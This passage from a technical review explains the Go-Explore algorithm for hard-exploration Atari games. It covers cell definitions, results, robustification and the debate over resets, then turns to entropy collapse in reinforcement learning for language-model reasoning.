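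Image-based cells also can't separate states that look the same on screen. This is a serious problem in Pitfall, where many rooms look almost identical. If room 40 looks like room 12, the algorithm assigns states in room 40 to the cells it already has for room 12. The route to room 40 is usually longer and earns no more points, so it doesn't replace the old entry. The archive then has no entry for room 40, and the search can get past it only if a single run of 100 actions crosses the whole room.

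### Cells from room, position and keys

Cells can instead be defined by hand-chosen features of the game. For Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues used the level, the room, the player's position on a coarse grid and the rooms in which the player found the keys it now holds. A flickering torch therefore doesn't create a new cell, while the same position with and without a key gives two separate entries in the archive. For Pitfall, they used only the room and the position.

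Short hand-written rules extracted the features from the screen. In both games, the player's character contains a shade of red that appears nowhere else, so the rules located the character by that shade. If the character is at the far right of the screen and suddenly appears at the far left, it has probably entered the next room to the right. For Pitfall, the rules also had to account for an underground passage that skips three rooms ahead and for the last room connecting to the first.

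Defining cells by room and position keeps the number of possible cells manageable. The 2021 paper uses squares of 8 × 16 pixels and ignores the top of the screen, which leaves at most 200 positions per room, so Pitfall's 255 rooms give at most 51,000 cells. By comparison, an image of 88 pixels with eight levels of grey can take about 10⁷⁹ values, although only a tiny fraction ever appear.

Known positions also help the algorithm decide where to go. A cell with no neighbour in the archive probably lies at the edge of the explored region. For Montezuma's Revenge, the 2021 version used the weight

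0.1^(L − l) × (W + (2 − h)/10 + k),

where W is the general weight 1/√(C + 1), h is the number of horizontal neighbours already in the archive (from 0 to 2), and k is 1 if no other cell at the same location has more keys and 0 otherwise. The level of the cell is l, and L is the highest level in the archive.

Suppose the algorithm has seen two cells on the highest level 99 times each. The first has no horizontal neighbours and the most keys for its location, so its weight is 0.1 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.3. The second has both neighbours and fewer keys, so its weight is 0.1, and the algorithm selects the first 13 times as often. A cell one level back has a tenth of the weight it would have on the highest level. This rule greatly improved results on Montezuma's Revenge, but similar additions had little effect on Pitfall. The rule also requires the designer to know that keys and levels mark progress in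 Montezuma's Revenge.

### Exploration results in 2019

The 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of cell. The times are for a single machine with 22 processor cores.

| | Image cells | Cells from room, position, keys and level |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 100 | 50 |
| Frames per run | 1.2 billion | 600 million |
| Runs that completed level 1 | 57% | 100% |
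| Average frames to complete level 1, successful runs | 640 million | 58 million |
| Average time to complete level 1, successful runs | 10.8 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Average number of rooms visited | 35 | 238 |

One run with image cells also completed level 2. With the other cells, every run completed at least seven levels, and the average was 9.1. A bug in the game inflates the scores of most successful runs with image cells, so rooms and levels are a safer measure of exploration than points.

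Runs with both kinds of cell were still finding new cells at a steady rate when they stopped. The best earlier agent with intrinsic reward had completed level 1 in 10% of its runs, but it had to learn a policy that could handle randomness, while the Go-Explore runs only had to find one working sequence of actions in a deterministic game.

The gap between the two columns shows how much a good definition of "different" helps. The algorithm reached the end of level 1 with a tenth of the frames when it did not have to use archive entries for irrelevant changes to the screen. The comparison is imperfect because the selection rules also differed, and the rule for the second column used neighbours, keys and levels.

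The image settings tuned on Montezuma's Revenge worked poorly on Pitfall. The search reached about 22 rooms, found no reward, and almost stopped discovering new cells after 500 million frames. Ecoffet and colleagues attributed this to different rooms looking alike and to the cells being too coarse for this game.

They tested the second explanation by doubling the number of grey levels from 8 to 16. The number of cells then kept growing and the search reached up to 30 rooms, but the runs exhausted the machine's 50 GB of memory before they found any reward. Finer cells evidently helped, but the runs ended too early to tell whether they would have been enough.

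When cells were defined by room and position, Go-Explore visited all 255 rooms of Pitfall and found trajectories that scored 70,264 points on average over 40 runs. Including the room number distinguished screens that look alike, because the algorithm derives that number from the whole route rather than from the current screen.

In these runs, the number of rooms and cells stopped growing after about two billion frames, but the best score kept rising for roughly another billion as the algorithm overwrote poorer routes to known cells with better ones. The score then levelled off short of the maximum of 112,000 points. Ecoffet and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, in which exploring from the stored routes no longer led to higher scores. The replacement rule may be partly responsible. Pitfall has a time limit, and the rule keeps a slow route with slightly more points over a fast one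 that would leave time to collect more treasure.

### Choosing the image settings automatically

A search for good settings on each game is expensive, and it gives the designer a chance to fit the method to the test. The 2021 version therefore chooses the width, height and number of grey levels by itself, and revises them at regular intervals during the search. It keeps a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames. For each candidate setting, it groups the frames into cells and calculates

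O = H/L.

H measures how evenly the frames spread over the cells. If n is the number of cells and pᵢ the share of frames in cell i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n.

This is the entropy of the distribution divided by its highest possible value, so H is 1 when every cell holds the same number of frames and close to 0 when nearly all the frames are in one cell. L measures how far the number of cells is from a target T, which is a fixed fraction of the sample:

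L = √(|n/T − 1| + 1).

L is 1 when n equals T and grows as n moves away from T. The algorithm tries random variations on its best settings so far and keeps the ones with the highest O.

The table gives O for a sample of 10,000 frames, with an assumed target of 1,000 cells.

| Grouping | H | L | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame in its own cell | 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 cells with ten frames each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
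| 1,000 cells, half of all frames in one of them | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Two cells, all frames but one in the first | 0.001 | 1.41 | 0.001 |

The objective is meant to avoid the extremes in the first and last rows. If every frame gets its own cell, the archive becomes too large to store and search. If nearly all frames share one cell, almost nothing counts as new, and exploration stops.

The objective caps the penalty L for too few cells at about 1.41, the same penalty as for twice the target number, but doesn't cap the penalty for too many. Ten evenly filled cells would score 0.71, more than the thousand unevenly filled cells in the third row.

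When the settings change, the algorithm converts the whole archive to the new cells, which can merge old entries. If the converted archive still has more than 50,000 entries, it runs the loop once more and then chooses settings again.

The published version of the 2021 paper reports that this procedure's constants also work on games not used to choose them. But the objective only measures how a sample of screens divides into groups, not whether the differences matter to the game. A setting that separates two positions of an enemy therefore scores as well as one that separates an open door from a closed one.

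### Exploration results in 2021

With automatically chosen image cells, the exploration phase found trajectories that beat the average human score in all 55 Atari games of OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. In 47 of the games, they also beat the best earlier reinforcement learning agents. Most runs lasted two billion frames, but Ecoffet and colleagues extended the search on three games where it was close to the human average, to five billion frames on Pitfall and Skiing and 15 billion on Private Eye.

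The margins on these games were small. The average result was 69,976 points against 69,571 for humans on Private Eye, −4,185 against −4,336 on Skiing, and 7,875 against 6,463 on Pitfall. The margin was much wider on most other games, such as Asterix, where the trajectories scored 999,500 points and the average human scored 8,503.

These figures are not comparable with an agent's usual test score. The result of a run is the highest score any episode reached in millions of attempts at a game without randomness, whereas the human and agent scores are averages over ordinary play. They show that the search can find a high-scoring route in every game, but not that a player could follow that route when the game varies.

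The score also had to come from a completed episode. In games with penalties, the state with the highest score in the archive can still lead to unavoidable heavy losses. In Skiing, where every reward is negative, the starting state would look like the best result.

In 2019, the loop found no reward on Pitfall with image cells. The 2021 version averaged 6,945 points after two billion frames, still without game-specific knowledge. The main change was the automatic choice of image settings, which suggests that the cells largely caused the earlier failure. But the selection rule, the number of frames and the computing resources also changed, and no published comparison separates their effects.

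When cells were defined by the agent's room, position, keys and level, Go-Explore discovered all 255 rooms of Pitfall and completed the third level of Montezuma's Revenge in runs of one billion frames. The levels after the third are nearly identical.

Some evidence suggests that the hand-made cells alone do not explain these successes, and that the agent also needs the ability to return to them. According to the published paper, an earlier agent with a count-based bonus used the same domain-knowledge representation on Montezuma's Revenge and scored only 12,240, while the policies trained on Go-Explore's trajectories scored over 1.7 million. In the robot-arm task, the control agent had the same cells as Go-Explore and never found a reward. The 2019 failure on Pitfall showed that the ability to return is not enough without good cells.

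### Earlier archive methods

Most parts of the loop have precursors, and Ecoffet and colleagues describe Go-Explore as an enhanced version of one of them, MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune introduced MAP-Elites in 2015 as a method for finding many different good solutions. The designer chooses a few features of behaviour, such as how much a walking robot uses each leg, and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm keeps the best solution found for each square of the grid. To find new solutions, it picks a stored one, alters it at random, tests the altered version and stores it if it fills an empty square or outperforms the solution already there.

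Go-Explore adds and overwrites archive entries on the same principle as MAP-Elites, but it looks for new places in the environment, while MAP-Elites usually looks for new styles of behaviour. MAP-Elites also alters a whole policy and reruns it from the start. A small change may affect the first few seconds, so the altered policy may never get as far as the original did. Go-Explore leaves the stored route unchanged and adds to its end.

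Keeping a record of known states and moving outwards from them is an older idea still. The E³ algorithm, published by Kearns and Singh in 2002, does this with a mathematical guarantee for tasks whose states fit in a table. Kearns and Singh noted that it doesn't work for problems with very many states unless some method generalises across them, which Go-Explore's cells do in a simple way.

Classical search algorithms such as Dijkstra's algorithm and A\* keep a frontier of known points and expand them one at a time. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the archive to this frontier and a run of random actions to one expansion. A classical search, however, can try every move from a point and then be done with it. Random runs from a cell may still miss an exit no matter how many are made, so Go-Explore never removes a cell or gives it a weight of zero.

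Sotirchos and colleagues follow the classical model more closely in SIERL, the algorithm that uses frontier states as subgoals. When the agent first reaches a state, SIERL adds every possible action in that state to its frontier, so the frontier includes the actions that remain untried. This requires a short list of possible actions and a way to recognise states the agent has seen before. It is therefore easiest in small discrete environments, where they report more efficient exploration.

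Planning algorithms that use the emulator also restore saved states, but they usually keep no lasting record of what they found. UCT restarts its search after every move. Fractal Monte Carlo, a planner that replaces simulated players in familiar or low-scoring states with copies of more successful ones, reached 5,600 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute much of its shortfall to its lack of a lasting memory, which lets it move back and forth indefinitely between the same few states.

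Liu and colleagues developed the learning algorithm most similar to Go-Explore at about the same time. It also groups similar states, records which groups it has reached, and returns to one before exploring. The agent returns by using a series of separately trained skills, so deep exploration takes a lot of training because every new connection may need a new skill. With domain knowledge, it scored 12,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 15,000 on Pitfall in the deterministic versions of the games.

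### Learning which states are different

The designer of the loop must decide what counts as a different state. Sotirchos and colleagues argue that Go-Explore depends heavily on domain-specific heuristics and a careful selection of interesting states. This criticism is fair for the versions that use rooms and keys, but less fair for the automatic image cells, which were made by the same procedure in 55 games. That procedure still assumes that screens which look alike when shrunk are equivalent for exploration.

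The assumption suits Atari games, where the camera is mostly fixed and the player is visible on screen. It would suit a robot with a moving camera much less, because turning its head would create dozens of new cells while picking up a small key might create none. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged that more complex environments may need learned representations, in which a neural network turns each observation into a short list of numbers that keeps the important differences. In 2019 they suggested several ways to obtain these, including networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images or to predict what comes next.

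Gallouédec and Dellandréa took up this suggestion in Latent Go-Explore (2022). They argued that Go-Explore can fail completely if its cells are not informative enough, and they removed the cells. A network learns a representation of the observations while the agent explores. Instead of counting visits, the algorithm estimates how densely the visited states fill each region of that representation and prefers goals in sparse regions. The agent reaches these goals with a goal-conditioned policy rather than a reset. They reported better pure exploration than other leading methods on several hard-exploration environments, including Montezuma's Revenge, and showed that the approach works with different ways of learning the representation.

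Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling kept the archive but changed how the difference between states is measured. Their network learns to predict how much time separates two states, so states that are close in time are close together in its representation. They presented the method as an alternative to hand-made cells, but tested it on only three Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Frostbite, whereas the shrunken-image method was tested on 55.

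Time is a sensible measure for this purpose. Two positions of a moving enemy are a fraction of a second apart, so they should count as nearly the same. Standing at a locked door with the key is far in time from standing there without it, even though the two screens differ by only a few pixels.

Later methods use similar measures without Go-Explore's archive. Sotirchos and colleagues describe two of them. Latent Exploration Along the Frontier (LEAF) learns a representation that reflects how the agent can move between states, travels to the edge of the known region without random actions, and then explores randomly beyond it. LEAF thus separates return from exploration, as Go-Explore does. Temporal Distance-aware Representations (TLDR) selects goals that are far away in time and trains policies to increase or reduce that distance. Sotirchos and colleagues' own method, SIERL (2026), relies on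 visit counts, so it needs a way to decide when two states are the same. Other researchers have used a language model to decide this.

Learning a representation still requires choosing what the network is trained to predict. The representation also changes during training, which changes the distances between states, so the algorithm has to reprocess its stored states to keep them comparable with new ones. If the network receives only the current screen, it can't distinguish two identical rooms of Pitfall, and neither can an 11 × 8 image. Either representation needs a record of the agent's route, which the hand-written rules for Pitfall supplied by counting the rooms along the way.

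## Turning stored trajectories into a reliable policy

The second phase of Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification, uses the trajectories from the exploration phase as demonstrations to train a neural network that can also play when the game varies.

### Why a stored sequence fails

Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) tested their policies with random idle steps at the start and sticky actions throughout. With sticky actions, each button change has a 25% chance of being delayed. A stored sequence with 20 button changes therefore runs exactly as recorded about 0.3% of the time, and one with 100 changes does so about once in three trillion attempts.

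Many of these delays are harmless on their own, because a frame lasts only a sixtieth of a second, but a fixed list of presses can't correct for them. If the character stops a few pixels short of a ledge, the next jump starts from the wrong place, and such errors add up until the character dies. A policy that responds to the screen can take one more step before it jumps.

To train a reliable policy, Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) chose a method that uses the demonstration only to decide where training episodes start. They point out that methods which mimic a demonstration closely, such as training a network to copy the recorded actions, may struggle to improve on it.

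### The backward algorithm

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, introduced this method, now known as the backward algorithm, to learn from one human recording. It works as follows:

1. Reload the game at a state near the end of the demonstration.
2. Let the policy play on from there, and train it on the game's score with a standard algorithm such as PPO.
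3. Measure the share of episodes that match or beat what the demonstrator scored from the same point.
4. When this share reaches a threshold (20% in their experiment), move the starting point slightly earlier and repeat.

Training ends when the starting point reaches the beginning of the game. At every stage the agent can already play most of what follows, so it has to discover only a short new stretch. To learn to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent first starts one jump away from the key, then on the ladder below it, then in front of the skull it has to jump over, then on the rope, and finally at the normal start. Random play from the normal start earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

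Salimans and Chen measured the benefit of the backward algorithm on a toy task called the blind cliff walk. The agent must choose correctly between two actions many times in a row, and one wrong choice ends the episode. With 20 choices, random play from the start succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the agent instead starts one choice from the end, then two, and so on, and learns each choice from a single success, it needs about 230 steps in total. In their experiments, training time grew exponentially with task length for ordinary training and quadratically for the backward algorithm.

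Salimans and Chen report that gradually moving the starting point from the end of the demonstration to its beginning was vital for getting any benefit from it. On difficult games, they also found it crucial to adjust the pace to the agent's success instead of fixing a schedule in advance. Hosu and Rebedea had also started episodes from states in a demonstration in 2016, but without working backwards from the end.

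For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers recorded about 15 minutes of play that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about. Training took 50 billion frames on 128 GPUs over two weeks, so they could not repeat it to check how consistent the result was.

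The agent scored much lower when the game varied. Its average score fell to 10,000 with sticky actions and to 8,400 with a 1% chance of a random action at each step. Random idle steps at the start did little harm. The agent had trained in the deterministic game, where the only variation came from its own choice of actions, so it had little practice in recovering from disturbances.

Exploring and returning also conflict in this algorithm. Salimans and Chen had to tune the entropy bonus carefully for Montezuma's Revenge and found no settings that worked for the full length of Gravitar or Pitfall.

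### From one demonstration to ten

Go-Explore gets its demonstrations from its own exploration phase instead of from a human. Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) also added sticky actions and idle steps to the training so that the policy could learn to cope with them. When they trained from a single demonstration that completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, only 40% of their attempts succeeded.

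Go-Explore needs only more computing time to generate extra demonstrations, so a modified version of the algorithm learns from ten at once, each from a different exploration run. All five runs with ten demonstrations succeeded. If the success rate had still been 40%, five successes in a row would have happened only about 1% of the time. Ten demonstrations probably help because a run with only one stalls if the policy can't master some difficult passage, while a run with ten succeeds once the policy can match any of them from the start. Robustification used 4.35 billion frames on average, more than three times as many as a single exploration run.

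The 2021 version kept the ten demonstrations and made several other changes:

- **Starting points.** Each episode starts from a randomly chosen demonstration. An eleventh, "virtual" demonstration has length zero, so the policy sometimes plays the whole game from the normal start. This can yield a strong policy before any of the real demonstrations has been worked back to its beginning.
- **Reward scaling.** Agents on Atari often learn from clipped rewards, which count every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. Go-Explore instead multiplies all rewards by 10/μ, where μ is the average size of the discounted return along the demonstrations. If μ is 2,000, a treasure worth 4,000 points counts as 20 and a penalty of 100 as 0.5, so the policy can learn that the treasure is worth the risk.
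- **Self-imitation.** A few of the parallel copies of the agent replay the demonstrations instead of playing. The network learns from a replayed action with a weight of max(0, R − V), where R is the return that followed in the recording and V is the return the network currently expects. It therefore copies the recording only where the recording did better than its own estimate.

Reward scaling depends on knowing how large a game's rewards are, which the exploration phase reveals before any network trains on them. An ordinary agent that has never found a reward doesn't have this information.

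### Test scores with sticky actions

After training, Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) tested saved versions of each network for 100 episodes, then tested the best one for 1,000 new episodes because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. With image cells, the policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 on Pitfall. The best earlier scores with sticky actions were 11,618 and 0.

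The table compares the policies with the trajectories from the exploration phase for eight of the eleven games. Trajectory scores are averages over 50 exploration runs of the deterministic game, and policy scores are averages over five training runs with sticky actions.

| Game | Trajectories | Policies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 | +132% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | +77% |
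| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 | +58% |
| Berzerk | 131,216 | 197,376 | +50% |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 | 0% |
| Solaris | 20,306 | 19,671 | −3% |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 | −26% |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | −43% |

A policy can score higher in a harder version of the game than the trajectories it learned from. Ecoffet and colleagues give two reasons. Reinforcement learning is better than the archive at making small improvements to the score, and a policy with ten demonstrations can follow the best of them, while the trajectory column shows the average. On Private Eye, trajectories from runs of two billion frames scored below the human average, but the policies scored above it.

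The losses on Venture and Gravitar suggest that some stored routes depend on timing that a policy can't reproduce reliably. Gravitar was also one of the games where Salimans and Chen had failed, though Go-Explore's policies still scored more than twice the human average on it.

Hand-made cells based on domain knowledge raised the scores much further. The policies averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human record was 1.2 million, and 102,571 on Pitfall, close to the maximum. The cells only guided the search, and the final policies still played from the screen alone.

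A score in the millions mostly reflects how long an agent keeps playing, because an agent that can reliably complete the third level can also complete the nearly identical ones that follow. The usual limit of 400,000 frames per game stopped the agents before they ran out of lives. Without that limit, one agent often passed 40 million points in about 58 hours of play.

The earlier 2019 experiments show why the end point of a demonstration matters. Ecoffet and colleagues cut their demonstrations at the moment the agent completed level 3. These demonstrations scored 35,200 to 51,900 points, less than Salimans and Chen's human demonstration, which stopped before the end of that level. The policies trained on them still completed about 50 levels on average and scored 666,474. The comparison isn't a controlled one, because these policies also had ten demonstrations and trained with sticky actions.

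Training a reliable policy was harder on Pitfall. In 2019, training failed on the full trajectories and succeeded only after the researchers cut them to about half their length. The shorter demonstrations scored at most 45,643 points, but the resulting policies averaged 59,494, so some of what they learned carried over to later parts of the game.

Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that Pitfall's look-alike rooms caused the failure on the full trajectories. The network's memory could in principle keep track of the rooms the agent has passed through. But the backward algorithm starts the agent in the middle of the game without that history, so the agent gets little practice in using its memory.

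### The dispute over resets

Go-Explore reloads saved states in both phases, which drew criticism as soon as Uber AI Labs announced the method in November 2018.

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, set out the objections in a blog post on the same day, before the paper appeared. He found the idea of returning to old states sound and had only mild reservations about the use of domain knowledge. One of his complaints was that the announced scores came from tests with only idle steps, while the comparison agents had faced sticky actions. He correctly expected that retraining would easily fix this. The announced score with image cells was 35,000, and the policies in the 2019 paper, trained and tested with sticky actions, averaged 43,763.

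His main objection was to the training conditions. He cited work by Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues on simulated robots, in which starting episodes from a wider range of states helped more than almost any change of algorithm. Starting from varied states may therefore explain much of an agent's advantage over agents that always begin at the start of the game.

Irpan also argued that benchmarks serve different purposes. Nobody minds how a program wins at chess or drives a car safely. Most reinforcement learning benchmarks, though, are easy to solve with inside information, which researchers withhold to find out whether an algorithm would work elsewhere. He placed Montezuma's Revenge in this group. On that view, if an algorithm relies on the game being deterministic or resettable, its success is weak evidence that it would work on tasks that are neither.

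He also doubted that a solution found without randomness is always a good starting point. Suppose an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny one is the better choice, so a search without wind would choose it. But if the archer hits the tiny one 10% of the time and the wide one 80% of the time in strong wind, the average scores are 10 and 40. The robustification phase would then have to learn a shot that nobody can make reliably in that wind.

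Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) replied that some problems require an agent to cope with randomness while it learns, for example because no good simulator exists and it must learn in the real world, while others require only that the finished policy be reliable. They expect most near-term applications to be of the second kind, since engineers train in a simulator first to avoid slow learning and damage on a real robot. If a deterministic simulator makes a problem solvable, they see no reason in principle not to use one. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two kinds and limited their own claims to problems with randomness only at test time.

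This is a good answer to the objection that resets are illegitimate, and the simulated robot arm is an example of the intended use. However, its policies ran only in simulation, and Irpan had been pessimistic about transfer from simulated to real robots.

The reply doesn't make the scores comparable. The 2021 comparison leaves out results without sticky actions, but it still compares policies that relied on resets with agents that had none. The score of 43,791 shows that the whole procedure yields a strong policy, but not how much better Go-Explore explores than another agent under the same conditions.

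### Returning with a policy

Irpan wrote that a solution with sticky actions throughout training and no control over the starting state "will be worth paying attention to". Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) met both conditions with policy-based Go-Explore. It keeps the archive but returns to a cell by playing from the start of the game with a goal-conditioned policy. The policy trains during exploration, so the method needs no separate robustification phase.

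Goal-conditioned policies often fail when the goal is far away, so the policy receives the cells along the stored route one at a time as nearby goals. It earns a reward of 1 for each goal and 3 for the last. Reaching any of the next ten cells counts, and the cell after the one reached becomes the new goal. The policy therefore doesn't have to follow the route exactly, and it can continue if a sticky action pushes the agent past a cell.

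Like a within-episode novelty bonus, these rewards do not shrink over training, so the agent always has an incentive to return. The network can still forget the route. To counter this, one in 16 copies of the agent uses self-imitation, replaying trajectories from the archive. This also helps the network learn from the rare, lucky action sequences that first got past an obstacle.

To limit derailment, the algorithm makes the policy more random only when the agent is stuck. It divides the network's preferences for the actions, before the softmax turns them into probabilities, by

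e = 1 + (0.01 × max(0, t − T))²,

where t is the number of steps since the agent last reached a goal and T is the number of steps that the stored trajectory took for the same stretch. As long as the agent keeps pace with the recording, e is 1 and the policy is unchanged.

Suppose the policy gives one of four actions a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. If the agent is 50 steps late, e is 1.25 and the favoured action's probability falls to about 93%. At 100 steps it falls to 77%, and at 300 steps to 35%, close to the 25% of random play. The algorithm ends the episode if the agent is still stuck 1,000 steps after the increase began. The added randomness can also help the policy escape premature convergence, since a policy that has settled on a useless action eventually tries others.

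After the agent arrives, it explores either by taking random actions or by continuing to use the policy with new goals, such as a neighbouring cell that is not yet in the archive. The choice is random with equal probability, so both methods start from similar situations, which makes this one of the better-controlled comparisons in the research on Go-Explore.

Exploring with the policy discovered about four times as many new cells as taking random actions in both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. There was no difference at the start of training, and the advantage grew as the policy learned skills that it could reuse in new rooms. Returning to the chosen cells also discovered about twice as many new cells as random exploration did. The policy's advantage depends partly on how cells are defined, because the algorithm can choose a neighbouring cell as a goal only if cells correspond to positions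 on a map.

Policy-based Go-Explore averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion, over ten runs each, and scores were still rising when the runs ended. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that Go-Explore's performance doesn't come merely from restoring simulator states. The Montezuma's Revenge score supports this, since it is about eight times that of the best earlier agent and of the count-based agent that used the same domain knowledge.

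But resets still make a large difference. With similar features, the version with resets scored about 18 times as much as the policy-based agent on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much on Pitfall. Part of the gap on Montezuma's Revenge may come from a bug that stops a player on the last life from advancing to the next level. The policy-based agent learned to sacrifice lives to save time and then got stuck, so the researchers ended its episodes at the first death.

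### A similar method without resets

While this work was under way, Guo, Choi and colleagues (2019) developed a closely related method, Diverse Trajectory-conditioned Self-Imitation Learning (DTSIL), in *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards*. DTSIL stores many different past trajectories and trains a policy to follow and extend them, without expert demonstrations or resets. Guo, Choi and colleagues reported that it clearly outperformed count-based exploration and self-imitation learning alone on tasks with local optima, and achieved the best scores of any method within five billion frames on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

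DTSIL also groups states into cells with domain knowledge, favours rarely visited cells, and returns before it explores. Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) list the main differences:

| | DTSIL | Policy-based Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Input that guides the return | A section of the stored trajectory | The next cell on the route |
| Exploration after arrival | Random actions | Random actions or the policy |
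| Extra randomness when stuck | No | Yes |
| End of training | Shifts to the highest-scoring trajectories | Keeps exploring |
| Sticky actions | No | Yes |

After 3.2 billion frames, the length of DTSIL's runs, policy-based Go-Explore led DTSIL by roughly 18,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 on Pitfall, even though only Go-Explore faced sticky actions. The gap would probably have been larger under equal conditions, because Ecoffet and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that removing sticky actions made the task much easier. They attribute the advantage mainly to exploring with the policy and raising the entropy when the agent is stuck, but they did not test these changes separately. They also adopted DTSIL's grid size and learning rate after finding that both worked better than their own.

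### What each score assumes

The table shows the scores these researchers had published by February 2021 on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions. Differences in the assumptions behind the scores matter as much as differences in points.

| Method | Score | Resets during training | Sticky actions during training | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and Chen | 10,000 | Yes | No | One demonstration |
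| Go-Explore, image cells | 43,791 | Yes | In the second phase | None specific to the game |
| Policy-based Go-Explore | 97,728 | No | Yes | Room, position, keys and level |
| Go-Explore, domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | Yes | In the second phase | Room, position, keys and level |

Each version of Go-Explore in the table relied on resets, domain knowledge or both. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the policy-based version only with domain knowledge, so they think it cannot be compared fairly with Agent57, which used neither resets nor domain knowledge. Latent Go-Explore also needs neither, but its developers emphasised how much the agent explores rather than its game score.

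## Language models: early convergence in training, archives in search

The difficulties that led to Go-Explore also arise with language models. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, its answers often lose much of their variety within a few hundred updates. Researchers have also adapted Go-Explore's archive for agents that search with a language model without training it.

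### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives a probability to every possible next token, so it is a softmax policy. The state is the question plus the text so far, an action adds one token, and an episode is one complete answer.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each final answer, for example against the known solution of a maths problem. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, describe a standard algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

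1. Sample a group of answers to the same question, for example 16.
2. Give each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Raise the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage, and lower it for the others.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.9. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the question contributes nothing to the update.

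This makes RLVR a sparse-reward problem on hard questions. A model that solves a question once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of getting at least one correct answer in a group of 16 attempts. If it solves the question once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 1.6%. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) builds a training set from questions that the starting model had failed in all of 512 attempts.

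An untrained Atari agent may never find a reward, but a pretrained language model has a fair chance of answering many questions correctly from the start. The greater danger for the language model is that rewards from easy questions shape its behaviour before it has solved the hard ones.

Every token in an answer also gets the same advantage. Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* that this treats the decisive and inconsequential steps of an argument alike. Training on a correct answer therefore also reinforces any pointless detour in it.

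### The fall in entropy

Researchers usually track the variety of a language model's output by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, averaged over all the tokens it writes. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.67 nats when their probabilities are 60% and 40%, and 0.20 nats when they are 95% and 5%.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that entropy drops sharply early in training unless researchers intervene. They trained eleven open-source models from four families with three algorithms, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

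They fitted a formula to the relation:

R = −a·e^H + b

Here R is the score on held-out questions, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. The constant a determines how much the score rises as entropy falls. When H is zero, e^H is 1 and the score is at its predicted maximum, b − a.

Suppose a is 20 points, b is 60 and the entropy starts at 0.6. The score then starts at about 24 and can reach at most 40. If entropy falls by 73%, the score rises to about 36. That rise is 79% of the possible gain, close to the 76% in the experiments.

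Cui and colleagues estimated the constants from the first 36 updates and predicted the scores for the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%. For a given model, the constants were the same whichever algorithm they used. This close fit doesn't show that falling entropy causes the gains. Entropy and scores both move steadily in one direction during ordinary training, so they would fit a smooth curve even if something else caused both changes, such as the model learning which solution methods work.

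The cause of the fall in entropy is clearer. Cui and colleagues derived that entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also tend to have high advantages, and rises when an unlikely token turns out well or a likely one turns out badly. In their experiments, the condition for falling entropy dominated throughout training, because most rewards came from answers to which the model already assigned high probability.

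Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for whole answers in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*. If the model gave an answer a high enough probability and the learning rate is small, an update on that answer lowers entropy when its advantage is positive and raises entropy when its advantage is negative.

Li and colleagues found that these effects don't cancel in GRPO, even though its advantages average zero. Their test model, Qwen3-4B-Base, consistently gave higher probabilities to the answers with positive advantages, and updates on high-probability answers change entropy more.

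The process reinforces itself because a solution that the model samples more often is also rewarded more often. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, gives an example from one run, in which the entropy of an agent learning to search fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

Low entropy also slows later learning. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) notes that without entropy control, the policy's entropy limits the size of its gradient. This is the plateau described in the theory of softmax policies. Separately, scores can stop rising because pretraining gave some solutions almost no probability.

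### Whether better scores require lower entropy

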